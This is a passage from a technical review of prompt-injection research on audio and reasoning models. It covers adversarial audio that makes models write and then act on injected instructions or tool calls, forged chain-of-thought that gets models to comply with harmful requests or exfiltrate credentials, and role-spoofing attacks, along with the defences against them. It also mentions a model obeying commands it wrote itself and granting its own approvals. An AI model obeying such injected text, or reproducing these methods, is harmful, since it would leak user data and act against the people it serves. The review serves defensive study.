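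The evidence is strongest for attacks delivered as a stored file. The file test on Qwen2-Audio shows that a file containing only noise can steer a model, but staff would notice if a meeting summary turned into hiss. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) kept the speech and added noise to it. For each target sentence, they computed one noise pattern that an attacker can add to almost any recording. They needed access only to the encoder, which matters because many companies combine an open encoder such as Whisper with a private language model.

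Ziv and colleagues first synthesised the target sentence and calculated the encoder's output for it, a sequence of $m$ lists of numbers $h_1, \dots, h_m$. They then searched for a noise $\delta$ that gives the encoder $g$ nearly the same output for any recording $x$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1-\cos(g(x+\delta)_j,\, h_j)\bigr)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 0.02$$

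Each term is zero when the encoder's output at that point has the same direction as the target's. If all the terms are close to zero, the language model receives almost what it would have received from the target sentence, whatever the speaker said.

They tested the noise on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections that they had not used in the search. On average it produced the wake phrase in 72.8% of the recordings, an order to unlock a door in 92.6%, and a threat to delete the user's data in 91.5%. Random noise of the same loudness never produced any of them. The recordings were of human speakers, and the researchers did not test playback through the air or compression. A company's synthetic voice is probably no harder to override, since the noise worked across many speakers and accents. The attacker would still need permission to change the file.

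No published test appears to cover the whole chain, in which a system synthesises an audio file, later transcribes it and acts on the transcript. The steps work separately in experiments, but nobody seems to have measured how often an attack would survive all of them in one pipeline.

### Checks on the voice

Liveness detection, one of the remedies for the Echo, is useless here because it would reject the company's own synthetic summaries. Detectors of synthetic speech have the same problem and are also unreliable. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a leading detector recognised at most 25% of the speech from one OpenAI system and 70% from another.

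Liu and colleagues propose a different check, which separates overlapping sounds and blocks a command if its voice differs from the user's. In their tests, it reduced the success rate of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%. It also blocked 35% of harmless requests when they added the sound of an office meeting in the background. In a synthesised summary, the check would have no second voice to compare, because one voice reads both the guest's request and the staff's decisions.

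### Signing the file

A cryptographic signature is a code that software calculates from a file and a secret key. If the synthesiser's software signs each summary and the email assistant checks the signature, the assistant will detect any later change to the file. This would stop Ziv and colleagues' attack on a stored file, however quiet the noise is, as long as the attacker cannot use the key.

A signature proves where a file came from, not that its words are harmless, because the software also signs the guest's request. An attacker could also replace this week's summary with an old one, whose signature is still valid. To prevent that, the company has to include the meeting's name and date in what it signs, and the assistant has to check them.

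### Passing on the text

The company could store the written summary with the sound file, so that staff can listen to the recording and the assistant can read the text. The assistant would then not need a speech recogniser, and noise in the sound file could not affect it.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach from content moderation. They made commercial models produce hateful speech, then tried to detect it by transcribing the sound with Whisper and checking the transcript. This caught at least 66% of the harmful recordings. When they added noise computed to mislead Whisper, the transcripts were wrong and the check caught far fewer. They then checked the text that the speech model had produced together with the sound, which noise added afterwards can't change. This caught between 57% and 93%, depending on how the harmful request had been disguised.

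The original text also poses risks for the email assistant. The guest's request reaches it without transcription errors, and the text may contain links, formatting or invisible characters that would have been lost or garbled in speech. The company has to protect the text file against changes as carefully as the sound file, since editing a sentence is much easier than computing adversarial noise.

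### Re-encoding the sound

If the assistant has to work from sound, the company can compress and rebuild each file before transcribing it, as Sadasivan and colleagues did with EnCodec. This restores part of the protection that is lost when audio arrives as a file instead of through the air. The assistant has to check any signature first, because re-encoding changes data throughout the file. Clearly spoken words stay intact, which keeps the summary usable but also lets the guest's request through.

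It is unknown how long re-encoding would hold off an attacker who prepares for it. Simpler distortions already look weak against some newer adversarial noise. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), a detector that compared the model's responses to audio before and after resampling, filtering or quantisation did little better than chance.

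A company can also look for physical traces of tampering. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) studied systems that identify speakers in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, and noted that an attacker may insert changes at any stage between the microphone and the model. A change inserted late can break regularities that the earlier stages would have produced. For example, some systems calculate a spectrogram whose two halves mirror each other. Attacks that altered the spectrogram directly destroyed this symmetry, which one line of code was enough to detect. An attacker who knew about the check could restore the symmetry, but needed a larger change and more computation. The check would miss noise added to the stored sound file, because the system calculates the spectrogram afterwards and the two halves match as usual.

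## A voice model made to say an instruction and then follow it

A language model writes one token at a time, using everything it has already written to produce the next one, so its answer is also part of its input. If altered audio makes the model write an instruction, that instruction stays in its context, and the model may follow it. No storage, loudspeaker or second program is needed to feed the output back to the model.

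The idea comes from Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. In their attack the user is the victim. An attacker alters a picture or a recording, and someone else later asks a chatbot about it. The change makes the chatbot's first answer contain the attacker's instruction $w$. That answer stays in the conversation history, so when the user asks a second question $x_2$, the model $\theta$ computes its answer as

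$$y_2 = \theta(x_1 \,\|\, \hat{a} \,\|\, w \,\|\, x_2)$$

where $x_1$ is the first question, $\hat{a}$ is the altered sound and $\|$ joins the parts into one input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the attack self-injecting.

The researchers had first tried putting the instruction openly into the input, as text in an image or speech in a recording. This did not work on their test models, LLaVA (which takes images) and PandaGPT (which takes images and sound). They also considered two forms for the poisoned answer. One imitates the marker that opens a user's turn, but an application may filter out such markers. They therefore chose the other, in which the model announces that it will follow the instruction, as if it had decided to do so itself.

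Their evidence consists of single examples. One altered sound made PandaGPT mention Italy in its answers, and an altered image made LLaVA talk like a pirate. They report no success rates and set no limit on how much they changed the sound. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) adds that the attack is not stealthy, because the user can read the instruction in the first answer.

Meng Chen, Kun Wang and colleagues developed the idea into an attack called AudioHijack, which they tested on 13 audio-language models in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. The attacker can alter a recording but can't see or control what the user asks about it, and he needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. The guest in the meeting pipeline could fit this description if he joined remotely and sent altered sound from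 his own computer. The researchers list online meetings as a possible setting but did not test one.

### A harmless sentence, word by word

Suppose a user uploads a recording of birdsong and asks which birds are singing. An attacker has altered the recording to make the model write "I'll talk like a pirate from now on", a shortened version of one of AudioHijack's target sentences. The table treats each word as one token.

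| Step | What the model has written so far | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | I'll |
| 2 | I'll | talk |
| 3 | I'll talk | like |
| 4 | I'll talk like | a |
| 5 to 8 | I'll talk like a ... | pirate, from, now, on |
| 9 | The whole sentence | Not set by the attacker |

At step 1, the context contains the developer's system prompt, the recording and the user's question. A normal answer might begin with the name of a bird, but the altered sound makes "I'll" more likely. From step 2, the words already generated also help make the attacker's next word more likely. By step 8 the sound hardly matters, since "on" is the obvious word after "from now" in almost any context.

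The attacker's target ends before step 9. The model may stop there, or it may go on to name the birds, probably in pirate's speech, because models learn from text in which people who announce a manner of speaking usually keep to it. When the user asks the next question, the sentence returns as input under the assistant's role tag. The tag is accurate, since the model wrote the sentence, but it does not show that a stranger's recording caused the model to write it.

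### Unknown requests and artificial echo

The attacker cannot know whether the user will ask for a transcript, a summary or the names of the birds. So for each target sentence, Meng Chen and colleagues took a 15-second recording and searched for a change to it that worked with 100 different requests. Sadasivan and colleagues had prepared their noise to be played over the air in much the same way, by averaging over random distortions.

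Even then, a new request could draw the model away from the recording. At each step, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, which sets how much that token contributes to the next one. In failed attacks, the user's request took attention that the recording had received in successful ones. The researchers therefore penalised changes that attracted too little attention. The complete search minimises

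$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[L(M(\hat{x}, c),\, r)\bigr] + \alpha\,\lVert \hat{x} - x * \delta_0 \rVert_2 + \beta\,\max(\kappa - W,\, 0)$$

In the first term, $M$ is the model, $\hat{x}$ the altered recording, $c$ a user's request and $r$ the target sentence. The loss $L$ is small when the model is likely to write the target, and the search averages it over the requests. The last term falls to zero once $W$, the average attention from the target's tokens to the recording, reaches the threshold $\kappa$.

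On Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral AI, changes computed for a single request produced the intended behaviour in 18% to 65% of trials with new requests. Changes computed over many requests did so in more than 77%. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points to the single-request attack and 1 to 14 points to the many-request attack, so most of the benefit came from the variety of requests.

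The middle term keeps the change hard to hear. The researchers altered the recording with echo, as a room would, rather than adding noise. They cut it into frames of about 0.2 seconds and gave each its own short artificial echo. The search starts from $\delta_0$, the measured echo of a real room, and the term penalises any difference between the altered recording and $x * \delta_0$, the original recording with that room's echo.

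The altered speech scored 3.16 on PESQ, a computed measure of speech quality that runs up to about 4.5. The better of two methods that add noise scored 2.23. However, the researchers compared their altered recordings with the echoing version of the original, so the score does not reflect any damage from the echo itself. They ran no listening tests, and someone who knows how a recording should sound might well notice the added echo. Christian's news article for Futurism, *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, calls the audio "completely undetectable to the human ear", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

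The article also describes a hypothetical case in which a phone or smart speaker picks up the sound from a video. Meng Chen and colleagues leave tests on such devices to future work. In their experiments, the sound did not travel through air, which could have weakened the attack.

### Thirteen thousand trials and two measures

The main experiment used ten target sentences in which the model claims that it cannot hear the audio, refuses the request, states a falsehood, passes on a link or takes on a persona. The researchers tested each target on each of the 13 models with 100 requests that the search had not used, for a total of 13,000 trials.

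For each of the five kinds of behaviour, the exact target sentence appeared in the output between 89% and 95% of the time on average. The intended behaviour followed between 84% and 94% of the time on average, as judged by three other language models.

One reason for the gap is that two models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes wrote the false claim and then corrected it. A sentence in a model's own context therefore influences what the model writes next but doesn't fully determine it.

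Only SpeechGPT largely withstood the attack. It said the target sentence in 23% to 57% of trials, depending on the behaviour, and then carried out the behaviour in 15% to 42%. SpeechGPT converts sound into a sequence of codes before its language model processes it, and it has only 1,000 different codes. Meng Chen and colleagues think that this gives the search too few options. Two other models that use codes have more than 16,300 each, and the attack worked on both. A tiny change in the sound either switches a code or does nothing, so the researchers had the search work with weighted mixtures of codes, which change gradually.

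Real meetings last much longer than 15 seconds. On Gemma-3n, the smallest of the models, the researchers altered 15 seconds of longer recordings to make the model say it heard nothing. It did so in 97% of trials with one-minute recordings and 58% with ten-minute ones. Altering 30 seconds raised the ten-minute figure to 89%. Making the model say it heard nothing is one of the simplest targets, and the researchers report no attempt to trigger a tool call from a recording of that length.

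All 13 models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the much larger models behind the leading commercial assistants.

### When the generated text is already the action

The 13,000 trials are good evidence that altered sound controls a model's output, but the high rates on both measures are only weak evidence that the model then obeys its own sentence. For eight of the ten targets, the sentence is itself the misbehaviour. A model that writes "The audio is empty" has already done everything the attacker wanted. The two persona targets do announce a later change of style, but the judges saw only one response and had to decide whether it clearly showed that style, so an announcement in a pirate's voice might have been enough.

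In a further, more informative experiment, the researchers gave three models, Ultravox-v5, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, access to a web search, a downloader, a calendar and email. Some targets were complete tool calls in JSON, a structured text format. Software outside the model executes such a call, so the model never has to read it again. Other targets were a sentence saying what the model would do, followed by an opening brace, the first character of a tool call. The model then had to write the rest of the call.

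In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of trials in which the exact target appeared, and the second is the percentage in which the intended tool use followed.

| Task | Target | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Complete call | 99, 99 | 92, 92 | 97, 96 |
| | Sentence | 99, 100 | 89, 91 | 96, 91 |
| Download a file | Complete call | 100, 100 | 85, 83 | 98, 95 |
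| | Sentence | 98, 86 | 78, 78 | 90, 89 |
| List the calendar, then email it | Sentence | 95, 95 | 85, 83 | 89, 59 |

On average across the two single-step tasks, complete calls appeared in 95% of trials and took effect in 94%. Sentences appeared in 92% and took effect in 89%, so the models almost always turned their sentence into a working call.

The two-step task comes closest to a real test of re-entry. The attacker cannot write the email call in advance, because its content depends on what the calendar returns. After the first call, the software adds the calendar entries to the context, and the model must continue a plan that is now part of its own earlier text. Ultravox-v5 and Phi-4-Multimodal usually continued the plan.

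Voxtral-Mini wrote the sentence in 89% of trials but completed the task in only 59%, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. An Echo accepted a spoken "yes" from its own loudspeaker, but here the question goes to the user, whose reply the attacker does not control. This protection is still modest, because no software required Voxtral-Mini to ask, and a user who had just requested something similar might agree.

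These results do not establish whether the rest of the call came from the model's own sentence or from the altered recording, which stays in the context throughout. The search targeted only the sentence and the brace, not the rest of the call. The simplest explanation is that the model copied the email address from its own sentence. But a recording that makes an address likely once could do so again, and the search had deliberately drawn the model's attention to the recording. In two cells of the table, tool use was slightly more frequent than the exact sentence, so the model sometimes called the tool without having written the target word for word. It may have written a paraphrase first, or the recording may have triggered the call directly.

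An altered input can also influence a model directly, without first making it write an instruction. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* describes altered images that made a model talk like a character, even though the model had refused the same request in plain text.

Two control experiments could help show whether the behaviour comes from the sentence in the model's answer or from the altered recording. A researcher could insert the sentence into the model's answer next to the unaltered recording and see whether the behaviour still follows. The researcher could also keep the altered recording but delete the sentence before the model continues. Neither Bagdasaryan and colleagues nor Meng Chen and colleagues report such a test. The examples from 2023 have the same ambiguity, since the altered image or sound remains in the conversation history beside the poisoned answer.

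If the sentence makes the model follow the instruction, an application can protect later turns by removing a suspicious answer from the history. If the recording does, the application has to remove the recording as well. Neither step helps against a complete tool call, because the software executes it at once. A check on the call itself, of the kind OpenAI recommends placing next to the tool, works in all of these cases.

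### Models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral

Meng Chen and colleagues also attacked three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer as online services. They made the altered recordings with open models, chose 50 successful trials for each kind of behaviour and sent those recordings to the services. The results are therefore success rates among attacks that had already worked on an open model.

Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft's Azure service misused a tool in 58% of these trials, and Mistral's hosted Voxtral-Mini did so in 65%. The researchers had computed each attack on the open version of the model it targeted. Mistral's Voxtral-Small, which has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different and much larger language model, misused a tool in 41% of trials. Only 14% of attempts to make it pass on a link succeeded. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of making a model produce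 an exact address when the attack was computed on a different model.

Transfer to unrelated models is weaker still. Meng Chen and colleagues call it insufficient, especially between model families, and *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks that alter only the audio input to multimodal models, also found limited transfer. A company that keeps its weights private and does not build on an open model is therefore harder to attack in this way. Attacking an open model takes little work. Computing and testing all 15 targets on one model takes 3 to 10 hours, according to the researchers' published code, *Artifact of AudioHijack (IEEE S&P 2026)* (2026). The attacker can then reuse each recording regardless of what the next user asks.

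The researchers reported the problem to both companies. Christian reports that Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft replied that the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and that developers can add further protection in their applications. Microsoft's first point is fair. The researchers call their targets voice agents, but they supplied the tools themselves, so the results do not show how a finished product with its own checks would have performed. Microsoft's second point leaves the protection to developers, who would have to know that a recording can cause a tool call.

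### Warnings, self-checks and attention

The researchers tried several defences, most of them adapted from work on text. The simplest was a prompt that explained the attack and gave the model one harmless and one hijacked example. On Voxtral-Mini, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most behaviours, and by more for refusals and links.

They then had the model compare its own answer with the user's request and report any sign of an injected instruction. This check, which feeds the suspicious text back to the model once more, caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless answers. It almost never caught false refusals, because they look the same as ordinary ones, but it did better on openly malicious answers.

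Another detector hid part of the recording from the model and measured how much the model's predictions changed. It worked best when it hid only a little. When the detector was tuned so that its miss rate equaled its false alarm rate, both were between 21% and 36%, which is too high for a service that processes ordinary recordings all day.

Attention gave a much clearer signal. The attack works by pulling the model's attention from the request to the recording. A simple classifier trained on the difference in attention between the two caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were altered. The 98% figure depends on how common attacks are. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and harmless recordings, the classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a service where one recording in a thousand is an attack would have about twenty false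 alarms for each attack caught.

An attacker who knows about the classifier can also try to evade it by designing the attack to demand less attention. When the researchers lowered the threshold $\kappa$ from 0.015 to 0.01, the classifier caught only 69% of the attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. The classifier also has to read the model's internal weights at every step. Microsoft or Mistral could run it on their own servers, but a developer who rents the model through an online interface usually receives only the model's output.

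## Outside text that a model takes for its own reasoning

AudioHijack plants a sentence in a model's context by making the model write it. An attacker who can supply text has a simpler option, which is to write something that sounds like the model's own reasoning and leave it in a web page or document. The model may then act on it as if it had generated that reasoning itself.

### Why a model relies on its earlier reasoning

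A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Suppose the email assistant has to decide whether the company's price list is confidential. It goes through the company's rules, concludes that the list is public, and attaches it to an email. Re-examining every conclusion before using it would mean repeating the reasoning each time, so models learn to build on what they have already worked out.

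A model's reasoning is a privileged input, even though the Model Spec gives a model's own messages no authority, because the model uses it to decide what it has been asked to do and whether the rules allow it. An attacker who can add a line to the reasoning therefore doesn't need more authority than the user. The attacker only needs to insert a claim, for example that the user asked for a price list and that the rules permit sending it.

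Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) presented evidence in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking more by the style of the text than by its role tag. They call the resulting error role confusion. Text that imitates a role gains that role's authority, even though an outsider cannot set the tag.

### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues built role probes to find out which role a model assigns to a piece of text. A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token.

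Real conversations make poor training data for such a probe because the style of the text nearly always matches its tags. Text in user tags looks like questions and requests, and text in reasoning tags looks like analysis. A probe trained on conversations might therefore learn to recognise questions rather than the tags.

The researchers therefore used 250 passages of ordinary web text with no connection to any role. They put a copy of each passage in each of five kinds of tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Random filler text kept the copies' positions comparable, so only the tag could cause a consistent difference in the activations.

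They ran the model on every copy and recorded the activations $h_t$ for each token $t$ of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves. For each layer of the model, they then trained a linear classifier that estimates the probability of each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{k} \exp(w_k \cdot h_t + b_k)}$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ for each role so that the correct tag receives a high probability. The probability of the reasoning role is the token's reasoning score, which Ye and colleagues call "CoTness". The scores for the user, assistant and other roles are defined in the same way.

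Finally, they applied the probes to real dialogue, which the probes had not been trained on. They accepted a probe only if it identified the roles in correctly tagged conversations.

### Style against tags

The main demonstration uses gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and a short conversation about growing tomatoes. The researchers arranged the tags in three ways and measured how strongly the model's reasoning registered as reasoning in each.

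| Tags | Average reasoning score of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| User tags around the whole conversation | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's messages scored only 3% as reasoning and the model's answers 5%, so the probe could distinguish the roles. Removing the tags barely changed the reasoning's score, although the score should have fallen because the probe had learned only the effect of tags. Even inside user tags, the reasoning scored only 2% as user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style affect the same internal signal, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

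One conversation is a narrow basis for that conclusion. In a longer write-up for general readers, Ye and colleagues also say that gpt-oss-20b separates the reasoning role from others unusually well. But they found a similar pattern for user text in 200 conversations with four open models, including gpt-oss-20b. Users' messages placed in tool tags still scored 76% to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool output.

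The position of text in the input can also override its tag. On gpt-oss-20b, untagged text near the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

These results expose a weakness in instruction hierarchies, the rankings of roles that OpenAI and others train their models to follow. Even a model that has learned to rank user messages above tool output may obey an instruction on a web page if it mistakes that instruction for a user message.

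### Forged reasoning in chats and agents

Ye and colleagues then tested whether role confusion changes what models do. They had a second language model write a paragraph that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that a forbidden request was allowed. They put this forged reasoning in the user's message along with the request. The attack didn't require access to the target's weights or repeated attempts.

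The experiment tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Without the forged reasoning, the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, the success rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for three GPT-5 models. Forged reasoning that gave absurd grounds for complying, such as the user owning a lucky coin, worked in 60% of cases, compared with 63% for plausible grounds. A model that evaluated the forged text as someone else's claim should have rejected the absurd grounds.

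The agent experiment is closer to a pipeline, because the forged reasoning arrived as tool output. The agent had to summarise a web page, and its working folder contained a file of credentials. Each of the 100 pages tested contained a hidden command to send the file to an outside server. The researchers counted any attempt to send it as a success. With the command alone, the success rate was 0% to 2%, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it was 26%. With forged reasoning added, the rate was 56% to 70% on every model.

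The forgery added both an argument and a style, so the agent results cannot show which mattered. To separate the two, the researchers returned to the chat attack and had the second model reword each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping the argument the same. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Another experiment, on gpt-oss-20b, changed one feature of the style at a time. Turning the clipped fragments typical of the model's reasoning into full sentences lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points. Replacing the phrase "The user" lowered it by 19 points, and changing "we" to the third person lowered it by only 3. A filter that looks for suspicious arguments would detect almost no difference between these versions.

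### A thousand attempts with one command

Most injections imitate a user, not a chain of thought. Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion explains these too by placing the same command in 212 different templates. Some stated in plain words that the command came from the user or a tool, others imitated the message headers of different models, and some gave no role. The researchers measured the user score of the command's own words before gpt-oss-20b began its response.

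Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose almost steadily with the user score, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. The researchers also estimated the chance of success $p$ from the user score $u$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the role that the template declared:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,u + 0.84\,d_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,d_{\text{tool}}$$

Here $d_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the template declares the user as the source and 0 otherwise, and $d_{\text{tool}}$ does the same for a tool. Among templates that declare the same role, an increase of 0.1 in the user score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, so the score contains information that the declaration alone does not.

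### Whether role confusion is the cause

The probe's score predicts success but may not measure its cause, because style could raise the score and also make the model comply through some other route. In *Role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, Mogford repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and found effects in the same direction, then tried to separate the two explanations by changing the activations directly.

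Mogford first pushed the activations along the probe's reasoning direction without changing the text. This changed the probe's score but hardly affected compliance. A direction chosen specifically to change compliance also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak. Mogford then replaced the activations of a forgery with those of its reworded version, which lowered the success rate from 75% to 25% on 16 harmful questions. But random changes of the same size lowered it just as much, so the result does not show that the role caused the drop.

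Two other findings are evidence that the probe does not measure the cause. About 95% of the difference in activations between the forgeries and their reworded versions lay outside the directions that the probe reads. The probe's score also stopped predicting success when Mogford compared only texts in the same style.

In a reply to Mogford, Charles Ye agreed that the probe's direction measures role confusion and is not the internal variable that drives it. He based the causal claim on the 1,000-attempt test, where the command never changed and the measurement came before the response. He argued that any hidden factor would have to vary with real tags, respond to false declarations and affect compliance, and would therefore be the same thing as the role. He conceded that the causal case is weaker for forged reasoning, because rewording changes many things at once.

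Ye assumes that a template affects compliance only through the role. But a fake message header might also make the command stand out from the rest of the page, which could by itself raise the success rate.

*Steering role confusion*, a follow-up from July 2026, provides more direct evidence for the user role. It compared gpt-oss-20b's activations for the same command after a user declaration and after a tool declaration, then added the average difference to the activations for a command that the page attributed to a tool. As the strength of this addition increased, the success rate rose from almost zero to nearly 80%, with 50 attempts at each strength. Subtracting the difference from the activations for a command attributed to the user lowered the rate to almost zero. Random changes had less effect.

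This makes it likely that something in the model's representation of a user message causes the model to comply, although the difference may include more than the role. The experiment did not cover reasoning. Researchers have good evidence that the style of forged reasoning changes the model's behaviour, but not that it does so through the role the probe measures.

Models may also use more than formatting to represent a passage's role. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a passage served as an instruction or as data. The probes scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even after the researchers reversed the link between role and formatting used in training. A classifier that used only formatting scored 0.51. A model's activations may therefore contain information about a passage's role even when that information does not determine the response.

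### Newer models

Ye and colleagues ran their attacks mainly on OpenAI models from 2025 and their probes on four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They also tried the chat forgery on three models from other companies, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and MiniMax-M2, and succeeded in 74% to 92% of cases. They report that by June 2026 leading closed models mostly resisted the forgery.

Open models from 2026 remain vulnerable to a more tailored version of this attack. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) hid text in a business document that an agent had to summarise. They took the text from reasoning that MiniMax-M2.5 or GLM-5.2 had produced when asked openly to carry out the attacker's task. The two tasks were to let an outsider read secret files over a network connection and to plant a backdoor in a code repository.

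Each table cell gives the success rates for the network task and the backdoor task, with 50 runs each. "Imitation tags" are reasoning tags that the attacker typed into the document.

| Target | Hidden text | With imitation tags | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Its own reasoning | 42%, 50% | 8%, 10% |
| | GLM-5.2's reasoning | 20%, 14% | 6%, 2% |
| | Ordinary instructions | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
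| GLM-5.2 | Its own reasoning | 16%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| | MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% |
| | Ordinary instructions | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Ordinary instructions always failed, which agrees with Ye and colleagues. But on MiniMax-M2.5 the imitation tags raised the success rate about fivefold, so style was clearly not the only cue. In a separate test where a chatbot had to protect customer records, imitation tags raised the leak rate from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash but made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Reliance on each cue therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

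Illendula and colleagues point out that the borrowed reasoning also contained the target's own plan for the task. The reasoning may have worked partly because the plan was good, not only because it sounded familiar.

The attack was also harder for the user to notice. When the hidden text was written in MiniMax-M2.5's own style and placed in imitation tags, the agent's final response did not mention it in about 70% of runs, compared with 2% when the same tags contained ordinary instructions.

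Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested newer closed models with injected text that imitated the user by combining a user's phrasing with fake markers for the start of a user's message. Because a model would refuse some requests from anyone, they also tested the same requests from the real user. GPT-5.4 carried out 48% of the injected requests and 50% of the user's own. Claude Opus 5 carried out 30% and 29%, respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, carrying out 22% of the injected requests and 35% of the user's.

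By this measure, the tool tag made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 5. However, Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters. A tool that removes or escapes fake markers would make the attack harder.

### Whether training on roles could repair the fault

A model could reliably identify roles from the last genuine marker, because an outsider who types the characters of a genuine tag produces ordinary tokens, not the special ones that the application inserts. Edelman and colleagues argue that even a two-layer network could do this. But in ordinary training data, the style, the apparent markers and the genuine markers all indicate the same role, so nothing in training favours the genuine markers over the other cues.

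The researchers studied this in a two-layer model trained on artificial conversations in which users and tools used different vocabularies. After normal training, the model handled clean conversations almost perfectly, but tool messages with user-like words misled it. When the researchers trained it to resist those messages, it learned to do so by looking for the nearest role word at the start of a message. It did not distinguish genuine markers from fake ones, so fake markers now misled it.

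In a larger test with a similar result, Edelman and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B who had sent a given passage, and both misleading content and fake markers fooled it completely. Training against fake markers did not protect it against misleading content. Training against misleading content raised its accuracy on a few kinds of fake marker, to 36% at most, but did not help against imitations of Qwen's own format. Training on both kinds together might work better. The researchers accept that future models may learn to resist every attack they describe, but doubt that adding examples guarantees a reliable mechanism.

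Ye and colleagues raise a further problem with training models to spot forged reasoning. A model that cannot tell its own reasoning from an imitation has to treat both as suspect. They suspect that the closed models now resist the attack in this way, by dismissing passages that do not sound like their own thinking. Such a model may also disregard sound conclusions it reached itself, which would make its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do. They report no measurements of these effects.

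### What a tool tag settles for returned output

When the email assistant in the meeting pipeline fetches the new transcript through a tool, the tool tag does not determine how the model treats the text, and a "data" tag would be no safer.

Ye and colleagues attacked models with forged text, whereas a pipeline feeds back text that a model generated. It is reasonable to infer that the same confusion arises there, because generated text has a model's style without any effort by an attacker. One of their measurements also supports this inference. They had each of the four open models write its own answers in the 200 conversations, then put those answers in tool tags. The answers still scored between 85% and 98% as assistant text. The evidence lacks a test of behaviour, which would compare how readily a model acts on a false statement in its own earlier output and on the same statement in a person's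 words.

The effect may be smaller in many pipelines because the forgeries that worked sounded like reasoning, and a stored summary sounds like an answer. The next stage may also use a different model, which could matter because MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning had almost no effect on GLM-5.2. A pipeline is probably more exposed if it saves an agent's reasoning along with its results and later loads both into the same model.

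A model can also misattribute its own output when no attacker is involved. Ye and colleagues describe cases in which Claude wrote text that sounded like a user's command and, in later turns, followed it as if the user had given it. They link to several examples but don't report how often this happens. An agent that needs permission for an action could in this way grant it to itself, much as the Echo accepted a recorded "yes" from its own loudspeaker. The application should therefore record approvals outside the conversation and not let the model infer them from the text.

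Rewording returned text before reusing it might help, since rewording removed most of the forgery's effect. But if a language model did the rewording, it would have to read the attacker's text, and its output would again sound like a model's.

Probes may be more useful, because the software applies the tags itself and can compare each one with the role the model seems to assign to the text. Ye and colleagues left this use open. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt their probes for a Qwen and a Gemma model in an exploratory test and obtained detection scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on whole artificial conversations made of random tokens. Those probes separated successful imitations of the user from clean text almost perfectly, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

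Such a detector would still miss the guest's request for the price list, because that request doesn't imitate anyone. It could also raise false alarms in a pipeline that reuses generated text. If a model's genuine answers register as assistant text inside tool tags, a probe that flags every mismatch would probably flag ordinary summaries too. A company would first have to test the detector on its own stored output, which requires access to the model's activations.

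## Prompts that copy themselves through generated messages

The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues hid in web pages affected only the agent that read it. An attacker can reach other models by also asking the first model to repeat the attacker's text in its output. If that output becomes another model's input, the second model receives the same request. Researchers call such text a self-replicating prompt and compare it to a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer.

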